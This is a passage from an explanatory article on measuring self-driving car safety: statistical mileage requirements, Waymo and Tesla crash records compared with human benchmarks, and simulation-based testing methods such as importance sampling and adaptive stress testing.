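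The monitor may do worse on the policy's real errors, though. Low sun that blinds the policy's cameras could blind the monitor's too. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which teams wrote separate versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. If 1% of the policy's errors happen in low sun and the monitor misses half of those, it misses at least one error in 200, or one per 2 million miles. Testing the monitor on 30,000 of the policy's real errors would reveal this, but the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to collect that many.

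A strong prior also helps much less once somebody dies. In the same example with 90% prior confidence, the requirement under Zhao and colleagues' theorem is about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 69 million after none. Under the worst prior, a good policy would now have the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, set in this example at one per million billion miles. A death would be almost impossible with such a policy, so it is strong evidence that the policy is dangerous. If the lowest possible rate were 1,000 times higher, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. Nobody can measure that lowest rate from road data, so it is hard to say which requirement is right.

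Even careful assessors can be too optimistic without realising it. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one safety measure isn't necessarily the worst for another, so an assessor can't reuse it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows a similar danger when records lack detail. Its example is a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a hazard. If the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail can still be overconfident.

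I think the objection is largely right when the prior is a developer's confidence in its own learned policy, but weaker when most of the confidence comes from a simple safety system that outsiders can inspect. Publishing the result for several values of $\theta$, as in the table, would at least show readers how much the result depends on $\theta$.

### Whether an earlier version's miles count

Developers keep changing their software while the miles accumulate. Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 cover three software versions, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates that the fleet drove about 116 million driverless miles in four cities over that period. If the versions had driven equal distances, each would have about 39 million miles, a seventh of the 275 million needed and less than the 51 million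 needed to estimate a human-like crash rate to within 20%. If every update reset the count, a company might never have enough evidence about deaths for any one version.

Adding up the miles driven by all versions of a policy assumes that no update made it more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, which could do any amount of harm. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They also cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, at which point another fix is as likely to make the system worse as better. Learned policies may be especially vulnerable, because retraining changes a network's weights, many of which the network also uses in situations unrelated to the original failure.

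A steady history of improvement doesn't remove this risk. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability-growth models, which project a failure trend into the future, to 51 months of takeovers by Waymo's safety drivers. In the 2020 paper, the researchers recommend such forecasts for planning but not for safety claims. Improvement also tends to slow down. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the average time between failures 3.6 times took almost 12 times as much total testing.

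Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper offers a middle course between discarding the old miles and counting them all. The assessor states a probability $\phi$ that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for 95% confidence with a 90% prior. The new version then needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further deathless miles needed |
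|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though it starts with the old version's record. This is because the method has to allow for the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. The old version's 69 million miles without a death are what an almost perfect policy would produce, so only miles driven by the new version can rule this possibility out. The assessor also has no separate prior for the new version, only the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

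The same calculation applies to an unchanged policy that moves to a new city, with $\phi$ as the probability that the new city is no more dangerous for it than the old one. Adding the two cities' miles assumes that this probability is 100%.

A separate safety system that stays the same through every update could justify counting more of the miles driven by earlier versions. If that system prevents most of the deaths the policy would otherwise cause, changes to the policy may have little effect on the overall death rate. Zhao and colleagues regard this as only a first approximation, because an update changes which errors the safety system has to catch. A new version could make fewer errors overall but more of the kind the system misses.

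Raising $\phi$ from 80% to 99% cuts the driving needed by about 150 million miles, so a developer may gain more from comparing two versions carefully than from driving the new one further. Replaying the same recorded or simulated situations with both versions can reveal many regressions, but can't rule out new failures in other situations. Past updates could also help. By the $(k+1)/(k+2)$ rule, three harmless updates in a row would justify 80% confidence in the next one, while 99% confidence would take 98 updates, or just over eight years at one a month. But the developer would need to know that none of those updates had raised the death rate, and one month's driving is far too little to show that.

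## What do the crash records of driverless fleets show?

According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That is enough to show that the cars are in crashes that injure someone far less often than human drivers are, but not yet enough to show the same for deaths. Tesla's driverless fleet has covered a small fraction of that distance, and the published totals for it differ.

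### Waymo's own figures

Waymo counts its driverless cars' crashes regardless of who caused them, and compares the rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 |
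| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 |

The counts in the last column follow from Waymo's percentages. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death, a reduction of 94.8%, so human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

With 183 injury crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's injury rate is about 14%. Three serious crashes are too few to measure the serious-crash rate precisely, but the 95% interval for the reduction in such crashes still runs from 85% to 99%, ignoring any error in the benchmark.

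The reduction in injury crashes was also 82% in two earlier releases, at about 170 million and 220 million miles. For serious crashes, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in the first of these releases, and Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction in the second. These percentages are consistent with a count of serious crashes that stayed at three while the mileage grew. The newest figure for serious crashes may slightly overstate the reduction, because Waymo needs the police report to class a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived.

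Waymo's cars improve on human drivers much more in some kinds of crash than in others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

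### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark comes from peer-reviewed papers by Scanlon and colleagues (2024) and Kusano and colleagues (2025). It is based on police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

A fair comparison between driverless fleets and human drivers uses the number of crashed vehicles per mile rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car usually collides with somebody else's car, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate for each driver. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure makes a driverless fleet look almost twice as bad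 as it is relative to human drivers.

Human drivers also crash more often in dense districts, so the researchers weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there.

The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so the researchers divide the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. They don't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those two comparisons than it should.

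The benchmark doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage is available only as an annual average. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does a larger share of its driving at those hours than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow, since none of these cities gets much.

A stricter comparison would leave out drunk, tired and distracted drivers, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in those states. The effect of Waymo's newer cars is easier to test, and it explains little of the difference in claims. In an insurance study covering 25 million driverless miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving 2018 to 2021 models.

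### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint study done for the insurers' institute IIHS, checked Waymo's record by a different method. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes.

The crash data come from reports that companies file under a federal order, NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, it has required them to report crashes in which driving automation of Level 2 or above was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Operators of Level 4 cars, which can drive themselves without supervision in set conditions, originally had to report any physical contact. In one reported case, a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Even in Waymo's current data, which include later reports, about 41% of single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle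 collisions changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 introduced minimum amounts of property damage for reporting a crash, closer to the thresholds for police reports. Waymo (2025) noted the change in the release notes to its data. Total crash counts before and after that date are therefore not comparable. Counts of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments should be less affected, because companies still have to report all of them, whatever the property damage.

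All the reports in the IIHS study predate the amendment, so Teoh and colleagues had to remove the trivial incidents themselves. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or happened under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known branding. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

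The result depends heavily on which crashes are judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Teoh and colleagues classed 25 as reportable, 39 as "maybe" and 308 as too minor, and counted the maybes as reportable to be cautious. That gives 64 crashes and puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate. With only the 25 clear cases it would be 88% below, and with all 372 it would be 83% above.

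But the researchers would have to be wrong about many crashes for Waymo's advantage to disappear. Waymo would match the human rate with 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139, or 45%, of the 308 crashes they classed as too minor. Police involvement appears in the federal reports for 16% of those 308, compared with 42% of the crashes they classed as possibly reportable and 68% of the reportable ones. If 16% of the 308 belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% below the human one.

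| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Reportable crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human rate instead of 4% above it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84% below its benchmark.

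Waymo's estimated safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark used. The IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is about 1.28 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers Oakland and the surrounding suburbs, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's current rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 48% below the IIHS one. The 48% reduction is substantial, even though it understates the improvement because Waymo's count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police and the IIHS figure does not.

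### What the comparison leaves out

Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with about 20% of the human crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder, so the roads probably explain part of the difference in injuries. Correcting for this would require mileage by speed limit, which nobody has. The Waymo and IIHS comparisons both exclude freeways, so neither applies to freeway driving.

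Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Six of those (19%) caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes (45%) with someone in the Waymo. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

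Many of the crashes that remain may also be hard to prevent by improving the policy. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice. Waymos rear-ended other cars 91% less often per mile than human drivers do, and other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often, though the second difference could be chance. The Waymo may still be partly responsible for some of the crashes in which it was hit, because a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to being hit from behind.

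Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough of its mileage. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 38 reportable driverless crashes in 2023, while Waymo had 16 over 9.1 million miles. Cruise would have needed about 22 million miles that year to match Waymo's rate, and the federal data don't show how far it drove. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's good results can't be assumed to hold for driverless cars in general.

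### What 271 million miles can settle about deaths

At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if a fleet drove that distance with no deaths, confidence that its death rate is no higher than the national one would be just under 95%.

Deaths per mile are also a poor match for Waymo's data, which count vehicles in crashes. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is double the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At the study's rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

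Waymo doesn't publish its fatal crashes separately, on the grounds that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It includes them among the three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. The conclusion depends on how many:

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Chance of so few at the human rate | Miles needed for 95% confidence of a lower rate |
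|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 136 million |
| 1 | 1.8% | 215 million |
| 2 | 6% | 286 million |
| 3 | 15% | 352 million |

With at most one fatal crash, Waymo could already claim a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. With two it would fall just short, and with three it would need about 80 million more miles without another. Waymo has recently been adding around 50 million miles every three months, so that would take about five months. Part of any difference could still be due to Waymo's cars driving on slower streets.

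The table also counts all fatal crashes together, whether the driverless car ran someone over or was waiting at a light when a speeding driver hit it. Waymo doesn't assign fault in its data, so readers can't separate the two kinds of crash in its published totals.

The best-known death involving a self-driving car was in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. A safety driver was supervising that car, so the crash doesn't belong in a driverless record. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of Level 4 cars, with or without a safety driver, in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. In the crash that led to Cruise's shutdown, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her, but she survived.

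### How well the record predicts the next miles

Waymo's figures allow a simple test of whether a fleet's past crash rate predicts its future one. An example on its safety page uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. At that rate, the fleet would have had about 96 more in the next 200 million miles, but the current total implies that it had about 46.

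The forecast was therefore twice the actual rate. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. A move to easier streets isn't a good explanation either, since the human benchmark was about 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles in both periods. Better software probably explains much of the improvement, though Waymo may also have revised how it classifies crashes. An insurer who relied on the old rate would have charged too much, but if an update had doubled the crash rate, the same forecast would have been too low by half.

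Forecasts for new cities look more promising. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A forecast of about 0.7 for Atlanta, made before the launch there, would have been close to the actual 0.81. The Atlanta rate is based on only about seven crashes, however, and a city with long winters could be quite different. Crash rates also leave out mistakes that happen not to end in a crash, such as driving into a construction zone.

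### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. TechSpot reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. The news site Electrek, cited by Fortune (2026), estimates that the total had reached 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The mileage is extrapolated from Tesla's earnings figures.

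Fortune puts Tesla's crash rate at nearly four times the human rate, and TechSpot puts it at nearly ten times. TechSpot uses a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which seems to count each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. The national totals for 2022 give one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles, so the ratio should be between five and six. Even that comparison is unfair to Tesla, because its count includes crashes so minor that many people would never have reported them, such as two in which the car reversed into an object at 1 or 2 mph.

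Waymo's reports are a better comparison because they come from the same federal system. Its driverless cars had 372 crashes of any severity in 50 million miles, or one every 134,000 miles. Tesla's cars crashed more than twice as often, even though they had monitors on board and the reporting rules had become less strict. Tesla's 14 crashes give a 95% interval of one every 34,000 to 105,000 miles, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. However, Teoh and colleagues removed incidents off public roads from Waymo's total, and nobody has done the same for Tesla's.

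An outsider couldn't easily have done so at the time, because Tesla had redacted its crash descriptions as confidential business information. According to Electrek, as quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), Waymo, Zoox and every other company in the database provided full descriptions. That may be an overstatement, because Teoh and colleagues found some redaction in nearly all the descriptions they read, though their data end before Tesla's service began.

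Tesla later removed the monitors from some cars. In July 2026 it announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities without a "notable" safety incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The company's head of AI software said the incidents it did report involved others hitting its stationary cars.

If "notable" had a clear definition, 380,000 miles with no such incident would put the 95% upper limit on the incident rate at one per 127,000 miles, or 7.9 per million, by the rule of three in the previous section. That is about twice Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes. A fleet that matched that benchmark would have a 24% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash, so the announcement was weak evidence of safety. Electrek also reports that government documents listed at least 17 Tesla robotaxi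 incidents by May, though many happened with monitors on board.

The mileage has grown quickly since then. In October, Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited. This would be much stronger evidence, supporting an upper limit of 0.96 injury crashes per million miles, below the 1.42 that Teoh and colleagues give for human drivers in Austin. It wouldn't show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo, because a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have only a 12% chance of such a record, and a fleet with twice that rate would still have a 1.5% chance.

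However, MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) puts the total for the same time at almost two million unsupervised miles. With two million, the upper limit rises to 1.5, and the advantage over Austin's human drivers is no longer clear. The totals may differ because of the cut-off date or what counts as unsupervised. The cars have driven mostly on slow streets and in car parks. The federal database held 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis by the autumn, with a median speed before impact of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

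Eight federal crash reports, including four of those 43, concern the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals that Tesla put into public service in September 2026. Four of the crashes happened in the Austin robotaxi service, at 5 mph or less and without injuries, and one of those cars had a monitor on board. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. One happened at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, and two others caused minor injuries. Tesla redacted the descriptions of all four test crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the software was to blame. Tesla's 3.11 million miles exclude both the test cars and the cars with monitors.

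NHTSA is also auditing how Tesla certified about 1,000 Cybercabs under federal safety standards written largely for vehicles with manual controls. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened the audit on September 3, the day the service began. Crashes did not prompt the audit, and its findings won't provide a crash rate, but they could affect whether Tesla may sell or operate the car in its present form.

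### Why disengagements are not a substitute

The disengagement rate, which is how often a safety driver takes over, depends on the driver's caution as well as the policy's ability. A company with few driverless miles may still judge its policy by this rate, because disengagements are far more common than crashes and their rate therefore takes much less driving to measure.

A company's disengagement rate, or how often its safety drivers take over, depends partly on when it tells them to do so. Suppose two companies test the same policy on the same streets. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so every 1,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over every 20,000 miles. The second company's disengagement rate is twenty times lower, although its drivers have less time to prevent a crash. A company can also lower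 its rate by choosing easier routes.

A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so there are no disengagements to count once driving is unsupervised. Requests for remote help can't replace them as a measure of failure, because a car that stops to ask for advice may be behaving safely, and a car won't ask about a problem it never notices. Crash records for supervised cars can still account for some takeovers. Teoh and colleagues, for example, counted a crash against the automation if a human had taken over only to try to avoid the impact.

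## Can testing or proof find failures before deployment?

Crash records measure a policy's safety only after it has driven millions of miles among the public. Developers would rather find its failures beforehand, by testing it in simulated traffic or by proving that it can't cause certain crashes. Simulated tests find failures that nobody was looking for, but only in situations the simulator can produce. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, but proofs about driving usually assume that the car has correctly perceived everything around it.

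### Making rare events common

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, and a policy crashes in one in 100 of those cut-ins and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then one per million trips. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so developers would have to simulate about 96 million ordinary trips.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. The simulator makes the dangerous cut-in happen on half of all trips, so the policy crashes once every 200 trips, and 96 crashes take only 19,200 trips. Each crash then has to count for less than one, because the simulator made it more likely than it really is. Its weight is

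$$w = \frac{\text{true probability of the cut-in}}{\text{simulated probability}} = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002$$

and the estimated crash rate is $96 \times 0.0002 / 19{,}200$, or one per million trips. That is the right answer with 5,000 times fewer trips.

The estimated crash rate depends on the assumption that dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000 (0.0001). If they happen on one trip in 2,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. No amount of simulation will reveal this error, because measuring how often a car meets a hazard takes real-world driving.

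The method also depends on developers knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the policy also crashes on one in a million of the trips without a dangerous cut-in, which makes the true rate about two per million. The test includes only 9,600 such trips, so there is a 99% chance that none ends in a crash and the estimate stays at one per million. In the other 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 105 per million. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over many repeated tests is correct, but almost every test here gives half the true rate.

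### From the first highway tests to dense reinforcement learning

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to complete driving systems, including one that drove from rendered camera images. The simulator placed the test car on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars, whose behaviour came from models trained on recorded traffic. The software ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous ones, made their conditions more common, and repeated the process. This produced traffic that boxed the test car in, with the cars behind it driving 20% faster.

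This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. The events were close approaches, measured by the time left before a collision, and not all were crashes. For the rarest event, which happened about once in 80,000 runs, 100,000 runs with importance sampling were about as precise as 250,000 ordinary ones. But the software had already used 500,000 runs to learn which conditions were dangerous, and using all 600,000 runs for ordinary simulation would have been roughly twice as precise. The method needs fewer runs than ordinary simulation when events are much rarer than this, or when developers can reuse what the software has learned.

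*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported much larger savings. In its simulator, the surrounding cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The network learns which car to choose, and when, through reinforcement learning.

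Such a network is hard to train because almost nothing that happens in normal traffic affects whether there is a crash. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data, hence the word "dense". In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained with those steps left in failed to learn. The scoring rule in the full method also penalises crashes that carry large weights, like the one with a weight of 2 in the cut-in example, because large weights make the estimate erratic.

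The main simulated test covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic but about 91,000 with the trained network, or about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common with the network as in ordinary traffic, but uneven weights prevented most of the potential reduction in tests. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary tests and got matching crash rates, including for separate types of crash, which is good evidence that the reweighting works. However, both sets of tests used the same simulated traffic, so their agreement isn't evidence that the traffic was realistic.

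The researchers then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual cars on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with a calculated 20 million or more in ordinary traffic. Their method varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. Adding weather, for example, would require data on how often each condition occurs.

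### What the 2026 tests found

Several of the same researchers have since tested a newer version of the software, Autoware.Universe, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran it for about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

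The tests revealed faults that no one had specified in advance. In a small roundabout, the car replanned its path when another vehicle edged in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two were in a particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. When the car had right of way, it kept going even if an aggressive driver clearly wasn't going to stop. At a junction, it stopped for a vehicle facing a red light because its prediction module ignored traffic lights.

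The crash rate is less certain than these faults. The 2023 figures for the same track imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. Even if each test had covered only 100 metres, the 2026 rate would be more than 100 times higher than the 2023 rate. The software, the route and the simulated traffic may all have differed, and the published results don't separate their effects.

A policy this unsafe is also an easy case. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a commercial robotaxi. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulator chooses which moves to make more common by estimating how likely each would be to cause a crash if a model of a human driver controlled the test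 car. The method could therefore do worse on a robotaxi that fails where people rarely do, because most of its failures would happen in moments that the simulator has left at their natural frequency. The paper cites a finding that over 90% of self-driving crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Companies already use related methods, such as subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million crash, the software might first find the tenth of runs in which the cars come closest, then vary those runs and find the most dangerous tenth of the new ones, repeating this for six rounds in total. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables limited these techniques.

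### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a policy will crash, which may matter more than the crash rate to a developer who wants to fix the policy. Lee (2018) describes the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and applies it to a system that prevents aircraft collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends it to cars.

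An adversary, trained by reinforcement learning, adds disturbances to the simulation, such as errors in the car's estimate of a pedestrian's position. It loses points if the run ends without a crash. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary with the best score has found the most probable path to a crash. For example, a crash that takes one error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9 and is 100 times as likely as a crash that takes five errors with a probability of 1 in 10 each, which scores −11.5.

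*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. Another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while the adversary altered the vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed, which puts its failure rate in this scenario below about 0.15%. With the trained adversary, it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs.

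The 94.6% figure is a poor measure of risk, because the adversary chose the errors. The adversary also failed at its intended task. Nearly all its crashes followed a single pattern and, going by the paper's average log-probabilities, required errors hundreds of orders of magnitude less likely than those found by a second method. The second method trains a diffusion model, a type of generator often used for images, to produce sequences of errors, then keeps the most dangerous 30% of each batch and retrains on them. It caused nine crashes in 300 runs. In four, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

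Those five are useful to an engineer, but in all of them the truck's estimate of the merging vehicle's position is slightly wrong. The test allowed only position errors, so the adversary could not make the truck miss the vehicle altogether or mistake it for a shadow.

Lee also describes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another. This could help with software updates, where a developer most needs to know which failures the new version introduces.

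### Covering the known situations

Testers can also work systematically through a list of situations, as in a driving test, instead of searching for failures. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe on 14 skills, such as following another car or turning left across traffic, and it passed six. It never hit a pedestrian in the tests at marked crossings, but it had a collision in 79% of the tests where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. A tester who checked only marked crossings would have concluded that it could handle pedestrians.

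Within each skill, the testers have to pick particular cases. For cut-ins, they used 11,701 recorded examples to find the realistic range of distances and relative speeds, then calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each case. They left out trivial and impossible cases and selected 36 of the rest, sampling more densely where the car would have to brake hard.

Passing all of these supposedly gives 95% confidence that the car has the skill, assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. For the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. But their own roundabout fault appeared only in one particular arrangement of two cars, so the assumption can be wrong.

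Counting scenarios can also exaggerate coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The others differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. The 14 skills come closer to real coverage, since they include crash types that make up 63.3% of crashes in the surrounding county. But those are crashes between human drivers, and a policy may crash in other ways.

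### Whether simulated failures are real

A simulator can be wrong about what the car's sensors would detect or how other people would behave. Either error can produce crashes that wouldn't happen on a real road and miss crashes that would.

Few studies compare simulated failures with real ones. Liu and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware.Universe among virtual vehicles on the Mcity track. They saw a variety of crashes that they describe as consistent with the simulation, but they don't report a crash rate for the track. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the real car slowed down but still collided with it. This kind of test can show whether the simulator models the car's steering and braking accurately, but not whether real drivers behave like the virtual ones, because the same traffic model controls the virtual cars in both tests. The researchers also gave the software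 the exact positions of all the virtual cars, bypassing its perception.

Researchers tested perception on a track with a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with each dummy. If the cases were a random sample, five passes with a dummy would still be compatible with failing up to 45% of the time. The researchers present the tests only as a demonstration.

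The researchers compared traffic behaviour in their simulator with crash statistics. Simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The close match is partly the result of that adjustment. It also concerns crashes among human drivers, whereas the test depends on how people react to a self-driving car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide simulated ones, from the drivers' intentions to their last-second reactions. This should make the crashes more realistic, but it doesn't establish how people would react to a self-driving car.

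Policies from Naumann and colleagues and from Sisask and colleagues had trouble in unfamiliar simulators, which is another reason for caution. Warner and colleagues state that they did not study the gap between simulation and reality.

A company with a large driverless fleet could measure that gap by publishing the simulator's forecast for each type of crash before launching in a new city, then comparing it with the crashes in the first few million miles there. The forecast should at least be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the fleet's average crash rate in its other cities. That guess would have been close for Waymo in Atlanta.

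### What can be proved about a neural network

Testing can only sample the situations a policy might face, while a proof covers every situation in a defined set. For a neural network, a proof can show that the outputs stay within certain limits whenever the inputs lie within a given range.

Take a tiny network with one neuron that decides how hard to brake, in metres per second squared:

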